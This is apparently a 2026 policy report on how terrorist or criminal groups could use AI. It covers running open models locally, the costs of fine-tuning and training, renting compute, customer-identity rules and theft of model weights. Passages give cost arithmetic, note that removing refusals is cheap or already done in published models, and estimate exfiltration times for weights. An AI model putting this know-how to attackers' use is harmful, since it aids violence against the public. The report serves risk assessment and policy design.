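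Test scores can hide some of the damage. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models act as customer-service agents that called software tools to look up and change records. None of the final scores changed significantly at 4 bits. But one model made 1,646 attempts to use tools it did not have, up from 649 at 16 bits. The test allowed up to ten failed calls in each conversation, so the model usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues counted only conversations with two errors or fewer, the 4-bit version scored 16.7 points lower than the 16-bit version. Most of the models they tested showed no such damage. Still, mistakes matter more to an attacker who can't easily try again, for instance because he has used up his materials.

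A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, runs faster because it uses only some of its weights for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3*, the developer's description of the model. This doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different weights and the machine has to hold them all.

Sparse models can run much faster than ordinary ones. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares one of each on an expensive laptop with 128 GB of memory. The ordinary model, with 70 billion parameters, produced 8 to 12 tokens a second, while the sparse one, which has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion at a time, produced 40 to 60. Sparse models therefore suit computers with plenty of memory but no data-centre chip.

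Sparse models don't seem to lose much quality compared with ordinary ones. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested a sparse model with 35 billion parameters against an ordinary one with 27 billion. Both solved the same number of the hardest problems, but a typical attempt took the sparse model 9 minutes and the ordinary one 46. The sparse model did worse on the easier problems, succeeding in 13 of 18 attempts, compared with 17 for the ordinary model.

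### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one gaming card costing under $2,500 trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI has continued to study open models, but its list of that work through October 2026 contains no newer estimate for a single card.

Epoch AI worked out the largest model that each generation's top gaming card could hold at 4 bits, about 28 billion parameters for the older card and 40 billion for the newer one. It then drew one trend line through the scores of the best open models under those limits and another through the scores of the leading models, and measured how many months apart the lines were.

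| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| Broad test of knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| Index that combines several tests | 6.3 months |
| Users' votes on which answer they prefer | 12.4 months |

The first three measures overlap because the index includes both of the tests above it. The fourth is independent and shows a much longer lag, but it is based on users' preferences, and users may prefer an answer for its style.

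The main weakness is that test scores tend to overstate how capable open models are, and Epoch AI thinks this is especially likely with small ones, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. *How far behind are open models* estimates that open models of all sizes are 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. If the lag for a gaming card grew in the same proportion, it would be roughly 11 to 22 months. That is a rough guess, and the private tests may be slightly unfair to open models, because testers often ran the models through outside companies that may not have set them up well. But the upper end of that range is close to Toner's estimate of a couple of years.

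The scores may also overstate what a card can do because some were not measured on the rounded version that fits on it. Epoch AI took many of its scores from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* notes that the company's index measures hosted models at full precision and estimates that a 4-bit copy would typically score 1 to 3 points lower.

Small models have improved a lot since Epoch AI's estimate. In May 2026 a model with 27 billion parameters scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index and took up only 15 GB when quantized to 4 bits. Two years earlier, the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro had scored 10. Frontier models improved too, so these scores don't show that the gap has narrowed. But for a terrorist, the gap matters less than whether a model is good enough for what he wants to do, and the capability he needs doesn't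 increase when OpenAI releases a better model.

### Longer tasks

Small models do best on single questions. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that models running on local hardware matched or beat frontier models on 71.3 percent of single questions in 2025, up from 23.2 percent in 2023. Someone who wants a technical passage explained may therefore lose little by using a model on their own hardware.

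Long tasks are harder because the model has to keep track of its plan and detect its own mistakes. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 16 open models with up to 32 billion parameters against GPT-5 on tasks that ranged from following one instruction to planning over many steps. The best open model matched GPT-5 overall but did worse on the long planning tasks, where GPT-5 wasn't very reliable either. In *Odysseys* (2026), models had up to 100 steps to complete realistic tasks in a web browser, and open models did much worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The best open model had only 9 billion parameters, so the comparison may not have included the strongest ones a private user could run.

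Models also become less accurate as they have more text to keep track of. *Staying on Task* (2026) found this in open models, most with 30 to 122 billion parameters. The testers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the models might do better in normal use.

Hacking tests provide the most direct evidence of what models on a private machine can do over many steps. For each of ten problems, García-Carrasco and colleagues gave local models a program's source code, a description of a known flaw in it, and two hours to produce a file that would crash the program. Even a model with 4 billion parameters solved most of the six easier problems, though two of those accepted almost any file as a solution. Results on the four harder problems suggest that models of the same size are improving quickly. A 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts,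 while one of the same size two generations later succeeded in 8 of 12.

Crashing a program falls far short of breaking into a company, and few attackers start with the source code and a description of the flaw. García-Carrasco and colleagues also used a card with 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the top gaming card has. But rounding the older 27-billion-parameter model's weights to 4 bits shrank them to 14 GB without lowering its success rate. A patient user with a gaming card could probably have got similar results from that model.

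Almost every attempt that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failed ones, identified the right part of the program. The hard part was making a file that worked. In one attempt, the model submitted 243 files with the same small formatting error. Someone who knew the format might have spotted it in minutes, but a beginner would not have known what was wrong. As in the biology trial, a correct explanation did not guarantee a working result, and a skilled user would have got more out of the same model.

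### Small models on drones

Some dangerous uses need neither a large model nor a long chain of reasoning. A drone can recognise a type of object in camera images with a vision model far smaller than any chatbot. By the formula above, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 20 MB at 16 bits.

Brian Fishman argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that this use of AI deserves more attention. Fishman, who previously led Facebook's work against terrorists and other dangerous groups, is the War on the Rocks contributor who expects relatively simple attacks with increasingly autonomous weapons. He thinks drones could already run open vision models that make crude distinctions between vehicles or people. Most armies would find this too imprecise, since hitting the wrong target wastes a weapon and does political damage. Terrorists who attack civilians are often less concerned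 about both. Fishman doubts that such drones would make much difference on the front line in Ukraine, where soldiers hide and use countermeasures, but a crowd of civilians would lack that protection.

Fishman expects attacks of this kind within the next few years. He discloses a commercial interest, since his company sells safety services to AI developers. His claim about hardware is better supported than his forecast. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* notes that Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airbases in June 2025 relied on commercial hardware and software that anyone can get. But a state's security service planned that operation, so it doesn't show that a small group could organise something similar.

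The advantage that AI drones give weaker groups might not last. *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* says that today's AI drones mostly use narrow vision and navigation systems, and argues that more general models would favour the superpowers because they have more information to give the models. This could well happen between armies, but it would not protect a public event from a drone with a simple vision model.

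Customer checks and limits on data-centre chips do almost nothing to stop groups that run models on consumer hardware. Fishman recommends that likely targets install electronic countermeasures and physical barriers, and that Congress make clear that deliberately adapting a model for violence counts as premeditation. He also wants companies that host open models to look for patterns of abuse, though he accepts that this would not stop terrorists who run models on their own machines.

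### Who would benefit from a private model

A private model is attractive because no provider sees the conversations, but it gives weaker help, and the user has to solve technical problems without a company's support.

This trade-off is hardest for a lone attacker. He has the most to gain from privacy, because a report from an AI company may be the only warning the police get. He can get the hardware if he already owns a gaming computer or can spend a few thousand dollars. But he has nobody to check the model's answers, so he would suffer most from its mistakes. A small model may be enough if he only wants to ask a few questions, but for guidance through a difficult project he might do better with a commercial service, where somebody is more likely to notice.

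A small cell needs only one member who can set up the machine, and the others can send him their questions. The cell could afford a computer with enough memory for a 120-billion-parameter model, although *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* warns that large sparse models become only marginally usable on such machines once a conversation passes about 64,000 tokens. But if an informer hands over the shared machine or the police seize it unlocked, investigators may find the whole cell's questions on it.

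Boko Haram's AI units already worked in roughly this way, with a few trained users asking questions for everyone else. With an offline model, such a group would not need foreign subscriptions or a reliable internet connection, and account bans would not cut off its access. Many of Boko Haram's questions concerned ordinary military problems, which a mid-sized model could probably have helped with. But the group would lose web search, and the model would have no information from after its training.

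Electricity would be a manageable problem. A laptop can run on a solar panel and a battery, and a gaming computer on a small generator. Running Kimi K3 on 18 H100s would take nearly 13 kilowatts before cooling, at up to 700 watts per GPU. An armed group could supply that much power, but it would need steady fuel, technicians and a building that its enemies did not find. A captured laptop would be easier to replace than the H100s, though soldiers who got past its encryption might learn what its owners had been planning.

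Criminal gangs can afford better hardware than most terrorist cells and often have the skills to use it. They also have reason to run a model privately even when commercial services would answer their questions, because an account ban could interrupt a profitable scheme. A gang that built a large enough machine could sell terrorists access to a stronger model than their own computers could run. However, the gang could keep records of their conversations, and the police might seize its server.

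## What it takes to adapt or train a model, and the part played by rented compute

A group without powerful enough computers can rent them by the hour, and with enough of them it could adapt a published model or train a new one. Fine-tuning a large open model can cost less than $100 in rented computing, whereas training a frontier model from scratch would cost about $1 billion. Most of what a terrorist group might want would cost closer to the lower figure, where money is a smaller obstacle than finding the right data and judging whether the resulting model works well.

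### The arithmetic of training

Engineers estimate the compute a training run needs with a simple rule:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the factor of 6. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce the model's prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as many operations, or four more, for a total of six. The rule leaves out the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, which is typically less than 10 percent of the total for the models in that paper.

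Researchers still use the rule, with adjustments. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions from training AI models, counts only the parameters a sparse model uses for each token. Kimi K3 would therefore count as having 104 billion parameters, not 2.8 trillion.

Converting FLOP into a dollar cost requires a chip's speed and its rental price. An H100 in a well-run cluster does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, roughly 40 percent of its advertised maximum. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of completed rentals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53.

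By the rule, training a small general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. One H100 would need about 58,000 hours to do this. Renting it for that long would cost about $160,000 at the lower price and $206,000 at the higher one. With 64 chips, the run would take about 38 days.

A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 6,000 times larger. It needs about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $950 million at the lower price and $1.2 billion at the higher one. Finishing in three months would take about 160,000 H100s, which at 700 watts each would draw 112 megawatts, not counting cooling.

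Both estimates cover a single run that works the first time. They leave out staff, storage, failed attempts and the time rented chips sit idle during debugging. A team doing this for the first time would probably get less than 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each chip.

### From using a model to training one

The table lists what a group could attempt, from least to most ambitious. Rental costs are based on a rate of $2.74 an hour, and the numbers of people and the times are rough estimates.

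| What the group does | Compute | Data | People and time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a small published model on its own computer | A gaming computer | None | One hobbyist, an evening | None |
| Runs the largest open model on rented machines | 24 H100s while in use | None | Someone who can manage servers, a few days to set up | $66 an hour |
| Fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 29 chip-hours | Up to 100,000 worked examples | One person with some experience, days or weeks | $80 |
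| Trains a narrow scientific model | Varies widely | A large specialist dataset | A few researchers, including a subject expert, months | Often thousands of dollars |
| Trains a 7-billion-parameter general model | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, 58,000 chip-hours | 2 trillion tokens | Several experienced engineers, months | $160,000 |
| Trains a frontier model | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 350 million chip-hours | Tens of trillions of tokens | Hundreds of specialists, a year or more | $950 million |

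Running the largest model continuously for a month would cost about $47,000, more than most of the forty European plots cost in total. But a cell would have no reason to run it for that long, and four hours would cost about $260. Newer chips with more memory make the job simpler, since eight of Nvidia's B300s can hold the model. Renting eight from one GPU provider costs $76 an hour from October, based on prices in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

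The fine-tuning in the example is cheap because it uses 20,000 times fewer tokens than the 7-billion-parameter training run. Some methods cut the cost further by changing only a small share of the weights, although *Hugging Carbon* notes that the frozen weights still add to the computation. Even if the first nine attempts failed, the rent would come to $800. The earlier experiments showed that removing a model's refusals is also cheap. It is usually unnecessary, because other people have already published models with the refusals removed.

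Training a general model from nothing makes little sense for almost any non-state group. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimated in 2022 how best to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. By one of *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022)'s methods, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 1.32 × 10²² FLOP and 220 billion tokens, which would now cost about $25,000 to rent. A cell that somehow found that much money would get a model much worse than ones it could download for nothing. (The 7-billion-parameter example uses roughly 13 times as much data as this method recommends. Developers often do this because extra training makes a small model better without making it more expensive to run.)

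Nearly all of the forty plots cost less than $50,000, and the 7-billion-parameter run would cost more than three times that. Zhang's criminal gang, with up to $1 million, could afford it. The frontier run would cost about fourteen times as much as Aum Shinrikyo's entire sarin programme. Aum's $69 million would have bought 25 million chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which on the same 2022 estimates could train a model with nearly 500 billion parameters. Training it would have taken almost 12,000 chips for three months and all of the money, and the model would probably have been worse than the open models that Moonshot or Z.AI give away, since those companies have had years of practice.

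Rental prices vary too much for any of these figures to be exact. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s renting for between $1.38 and $12.29 an hour. The 7-billion-parameter run could therefore cost from $80,000 to more than $700,000. Even at the lowest rate, the frontier run would cost about $480 million.

### Narrow scientific models

Training a model is usually either pointless or too expensive. The main exception is models for a single scientific field, which can be small and which a general model may not be able to replace. Maiwald and colleagues' figures for retraining their largest protein model imply that training it from scratch cost at least $9,000 to $16,000.

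Chemistry has similar models. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) measures their training compute in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the speed and rental price used above, one petaflop-day takes 60 chip-hours and costs about $164. Both a university group and a terrorist group with modest funds can afford many petaflop-days.

Even with cheap compute, a terrorist group might still be unable to build such a model. The people who have built them are mostly trained scientists with a curated dataset and colleagues who can recognize nonsensical output. Someone who uses a model to predict how a protein will behave must also still do all the laboratory work.

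### Data

Text for a general model is plentiful until the model gets very large. For a model with a trillion parameters, two of the 2022 paper's three methods gave recommended totals of 26.5 trillion and 94.1 trillion tokens. Companies that train at that scale work hard to find and clean enough text, and some buy text.

A terrorist group adapting a model would want a small amount of very specific data, which would be hard to get. Much of the knowledge needed to make a difficult weapon work is in laboratory notebooks, classified files or the heads of people who have done it. Scientific papers report what worked, usually leave out the failures that took up most of the time, and are written for readers with the right training. A group that fine-tuned a model on published papers might be using material that was already in its training data. The fine-tuning might make the model refuse fewer questions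 on the subject, or sound more like an expert, without adding much to its knowledge.

This protection is weaker in biology. Scientists publish protein and gene sequences in large public databases, which is why Maiwald and colleagues could restore their filtered models' abilities so cheaply. Records of what a sequence does in the real world are scarcer because each one requires an experiment. Governments that want to use data as a control should therefore concentrate on results that are expensive to reproduce and not yet public, since a dataset already on the internet is as hard to recall as a set of model weights.

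A group could also have a stronger model write its training examples. This would be cheap, but the stronger model would already have to give good answers on the subject, so the group might as well use it directly. The method would mainly help someone who wants to give an ability to a smaller model that runs offline.

### Knowing whether the model is right

Hobbyists have been fine-tuning language models for years, including a YouTuber whose model Hugging Face blocked in 2022. Good software now handles much of the engineering, and AI coding assistants can help with the rest.

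These hobbyists could judge their results by talking to the model, since anyone can tell whether a chatbot imitates a forum or writes the kind of story they wanted. Checking whether a model's account of a chemical process is correct is much harder. Training software reports an error score, but a falling score shows only that the model is getting better at predicting its training text, including any mistakes in it.

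Companies also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the computation this takes by adding up the work of generating the answers, running them through a reference copy of the model, and updating the weights. By the rule above, this comes to about ten operations per parameter per token, against six for ordinary training. The extra computation is affordable, but scoring the answers is the hard part. A computer can check a mathematics answer or run a program to see whether it works, but to score advice about a physical weapon, someone would have to know the answer or try it, and trying it uses up materials and may attract attention or kill the person who does it.

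Hacking is the worrying exception, because software can check whether an attempt to break into a test machine succeeded. A criminal gang with a few good programmers could score thousands of attempts this way. Expertise is therefore a weaker barrier for a terrorist group interested in cyberattacks than it would be in chemistry or biology.

A group that already has experts can judge a model's answers but has less need for a specially trained model. Fine-tuning would help such a group most if it had good private data, such as years of workshop records. An armed group that holds territory might have such data. The former Boko Haram members didn't describe any, and their AI units put their questions to ordinary chatbots.

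### Renting the machines

Customers who rent compute do not have to buy or run the chips themselves. Mondaq's *GPUaaS*, a legal overview of the business, describes renting as paying for access to hardware without having to own or physically control it. A terrorist who rents also does not have to move chips across a border or keep them in a flat where the police might find them.

The large clouds, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rent AI chips alongside many other services. They charge the most, with a median of $7.89 an hour for an H100, according to IntuitionLabs. Google's list price for a machine with eight H100s is $88.49 an hour. These companies usually ask new customers for a payment card and contact details, and require them to request permission before renting many advanced chips. They are probably the most likely to check names against a sanctions list, because they have compliance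 departments and a lot of other business to lose. Still, someone who wants a few chips for an afternoon can often get them without speaking to anyone.

Smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, charge a median of $4.17. Their checks on customers vary. Large customers negotiate with sales staff and sign contracts, while small ones may only have to register on a website.

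Peer-to-peer marketplaces are even cheaper. They offer spare capacity from independent data centres and other owners, so the company that takes the payment may not run the machine. This splits responsibility between the marketplace, which knows the account but not the machine, and the owner, who may know only that somebody has rented it. Tenants also have to trust an unknown owner who might be able to look at their files, which should deter careful terrorists.

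Little public evidence shows how well these companies check their customers' identities. Hetzner, a German hosting company, has adopted a relatively strict automated check for new customers. The Paypers' *Hetzner integrates iDenfy KYC for cloud onboarding verification* reports that customers submit a government-issued document and take a live selfie, and that staff review irregular cases. The vendor, iDenfy, claims 99.8 percent accuracy. The check replaced a slower manual process, so better identification need not drive honest customers away. The check has the same limits as identity checks on chatbot accounts.

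A regulator could send test customers to each kind of provider with the same modest request. Some would use real documents, some false ones, and some a name similar to one on a sanctions list. The test would cost little and would show whether careful and careless providers differ enough to justify a law.

For much of 2026, a shortage of chips may have kept out more small customers than identity checks did. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March, and that short-term capacity was sold out for all types of GPU. By October, H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. These increases run against the long-term fall in computing costs that Pilz and colleagues described, and they may not last. In late November SpaceX cut its short-term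 rates for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*. Even during a shortage, an extra few dollars an hour hardly matters to someone who needs eight chips for an afternoon, though it does to a company renting 10,000.

### The American rule that never arrived

Since January 2021, the United States has considered making cloud companies identify their foreign customers. An executive order issued that month, in the last days of the first Trump administration, required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have to verify the identity of foreigners who open or keep accounts. Commerce published its proposal on 29 January 2024 (Justia, 2024).

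By then President Biden had issued a second order, on AI, so the proposal had two parts. A provider would have to check identities, and it would have to tell Commerce when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious hacking. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, and a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts.

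The proposal covered much more than the rental of AI chips. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* says it would also have covered services that direct or speed up internet traffic, and would have required audits and government approval of each company's programme for identifying customers. Industry objected in April 2024. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, argued that the definition of a covered service had no "coherent and rational scope" and that the rule didn't make clear what would count as an adequate programme. It wanted Commerce to refine the rule's key concepts before adopting anything (i2Coalition, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) accepted the proposal's aim of addressing national security concerns.

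The trade group had a point about scope, because a rule for everyone who rents a server is expensive to enforce and most servers have nothing to do with AI. That is a reason to narrow the rule to advanced chips, which Commerce doesn't seem to have done. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training but left the older order on customer identity in place. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* from March 2025 as proposed but not final. No final rule or formal withdrawal appears to have followed, so American cloud companies still decide for themselves how carefully to identify most of their customers.

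The rule would have had gaps even if Commerce had finished it. It concerned foreigners, so it would have placed few demands on a lone attacker in Ohio, although providers would have needed a way to tell which customers were foreign. It covered foreign resellers of American services but not independent data centres abroad.

Congress has been working on a different problem, that of Chinese companies renting the advanced chips they could not buy. They could do this because Commerce said in a 2009 opinion that a company renting out computing capacity was not the exporter of what its customers produced with it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let Commerce regulate such remote access, and in March the bill was waiting in a Senate committee. The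 Senate's version applies to people and organisations tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains. It would not cover a cell in Europe or an armed group in Nigeria. The remote-access rule that Commerce issued in November is not aimed at such groups either. It has chip exporters ask about data centres' customers in order to find companies from China and other listed countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

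### Whether a provider would notice

Researchers who want cloud companies to check their customers have mostly had frontier developers in mind. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that, above a compute threshold, providers ask customers for identity documents and what the computing is for. Providers would then watch for use that doesn't match, such as when a customer who said he would run a finished model appears to be training one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers refuse unverified customers who want more than a set amount of compute.

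Such a threshold makes sense for the frontier run. Anyone who wants 160,000 chips has to negotiate for months, and the provider's executives will know exactly who the customer is. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that a customer might divide a large run among several providers, and recommends linking accounts to real people and companies partly for that reason. But it favours thorough checks on a few large customers over identifying everyone. The fine-tuning job in the table is about 12 million times smaller than the frontier run. It needs eight chips for less than four hours, so a terrorist who rented them would have no reason to divide the work and would look to the provider like a student with a project.

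A compute provider can see who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and roughly whether the customer is training a model or running one. It generally doesn't see what the model is for. Companies that rent out bare machines usually promise not to look inside them, and hospitals, banks and software firms rely on that promise. If providers read customers' files to look for terrorists, they would intrude on a very large number of lawful users and might find no one. Customers could also encrypt much of what they store.

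Compute providers have good reasons to look for some kinds of bad customer. Fraudsters leave unpaid bills, and people who send malware from rented servers can get the provider's internet addresses blocked. A provider that watches for stolen cards and attacks on other networks may catch a careless criminal gang, but it would probably miss a terrorist who paid with his own card and didn't use the chips to attack other networks.

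A provider can more easily notice a customer of a managed service, where the provider runs the training software or the model itself. The customer uploads examples or sends requests, and the provider can screen both, as AI companies already do with chatbots. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, objects that the Senate bill covers only raw infrastructure and omits managed platforms on which a customer could train the same model. IAPS is concerned with China, but the omission also matters for non-state actors, because a law limited to raw infrastructure would place the most demands on the companies least able to see what their customers are doing.

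The larger customers in the table are easier to notice. Renting 24 H100s for a month, or 64 for 38 days, costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a provider can afford to call the customer, check that the company exists and ask what it does. A plausible front company might pass these checks, but it would need documents, a bank account and someone to answer the phone, all of which leave evidence.

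For customers who rent little compute, identity records are more useful to the police than to the provider. A provider that knows only a customer's card details will rarely suspect him, but an investigator who already has a suspect's name could ask the main providers whether he has rented advanced chips, when, and whether the rented disk still exists. This supports a modest rule under which anyone who rents an advanced AI chip would prove his identity once, and the provider would check sanctions lists and keep rental records for a fixed period. Nobody would read the contents of his machine without a court order. The rule should cover marketplaces as well as clouds, since a determined customer will avoid a company that checks carefully and use another. It would not stop a group that has a supporter with a clean record or uses a foreign provider. It would also reduce legitimate users' privacy,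 though much less than identity checks on everyone who talks to a chatbot would.

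## Theft and copying of closed models

Training a frontier model costs about $1 billion, so a terrorist group that wanted its own copy of a closed model would have to steal it or get it from someone who had it. No non-state actor is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. But people have leaked weights that a developer had shared with them, and others have used a restricted model without permission.

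### What a thief would need

A thief would first need a way into the developer's systems, or help from an insider. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 methods of attack, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. The 32 experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

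The thief would then have to copy a very large file without anyone noticing. If a closed model were as large as Kimi K3, its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. The time needed to send them over a network is easy to work out:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

The transfer would take about 12 hours at a gigabit per second, 52 days at 10 megabits per second, and about 17 months at one megabit per second. Compressing the copy would shorten these times, but a developer that limits outgoing data could still have days or weeks to notice the theft.

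Anthropic restricted outgoing network traffic in May 2025, partly to make model weights harder to steal, according to Crouse (2025) in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the output of a developer's servers to lengthen the time needed for covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years. RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits would work very well without hindering legitimate use, while others thought they would not work very well and would hinder it. An insider might avoid the network altogether, since a few terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive.

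After the theft, the group would need a couple of dozen data-centre chips and people who could get the model working. Open-weight models come with instructions and widely used software, but a stolen model might depend on software the developer never released. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the model's design from the structure of its weights, though this would take an experienced engineer.

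A stolen model would also lose its advantage quickly. The best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so a thief would usually gain about half a year over someone who waited for a comparable open model. For most terrorist groups, that lead would not justify the effort of theft, unless the stolen model had a dangerous ability that open developers had left out of theirs.

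### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC), meaning the people, time and money available for a single operation. Each of its five security levels (SL) should stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, uses the same classes.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Level that should stop them |
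|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but useful access | Major criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
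| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Most terrorist groups would fall below OC3 because they do not have ten experienced hackers. A typical European cell could have afforded a $10,000 operation but would still have needed someone able to carry it out. Aum Shinrikyo had more money than an OC4 operation requires, but OC4 attackers also have legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and a sect can't easily buy either.

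Criminal gangs vary just as much in capability. Zhang's example, five people with about a week, falls well short of OC3. The major hacking groups that reach OC3 are the most likely non-state thieves because they have the skills and could sell what they stole.

SL2 consists mostly of ordinary good practice, applied thoroughly, and does not cover insiders. SL3 adds protection against them. A developer at this level gives fewer people access to the weights, makes them work through software that reduces the risk of copying, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. It also hires an expert outside team to test its defences and maintains two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5.

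These levels are based on expert judgment because there are no thefts to count. The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about states, so the framework is probably more reliable for terrorists and criminals than for intelligence agencies.

### What developers claim

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic describes ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", whereas its earlier standard covered opportunistic theft. The scale is Anthropic's own and does not match RAND's. In a 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic said that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that the company had kept improving the safeguards.

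Eight days before announcing the change, however, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. Previously, the only insiders excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. RAND's SL3 is supposed to protect against even a senior member of the research team, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3. This gap is serious because bribing an employee may be a gang's easiest way to steal a model.

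Another developer, apparently Google DeepMind, recommends weaker security for weapons risks. Its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends only security level 2 for a model that gives a first level of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reasoning is that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to carry out an OC3 theft. That is probably true of most terrorists, but they may use a model that someone else has stolen. The same framework recommends level 4 for a model that reaches a first level of automating AI research.

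OpenAI says it designed its security programme for threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states", according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). The statement identifies the attackers the company hopes to stop, but not how much effort getting past its defences would take. Bengio and colleagues point out that other developers have made no public commitments on security.

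Outsiders have little basis for judging these claims. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would itself assess whether it was "highly protected" against non-state thieves. Another RAND study examined how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries enforce security standards. It concluded that a working system needs capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks and means of enforcement. A voluntary policy can set requirements, but it does not by itself provide independent checks or penalties.

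### Leaked weights and unauthorised use

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The models were Meta's LLaMA, in March 2023, and one from Mistral, in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked its model. Both developers had shared the weights with selected outsiders, so the leaks are much better evidence about the risks of such sharing than about how well a laboratory can guard weights it never shares.

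The best-known incident of 2026 involved use of a model, with no known copying of its weights. In April, a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities, but a security executive said that thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

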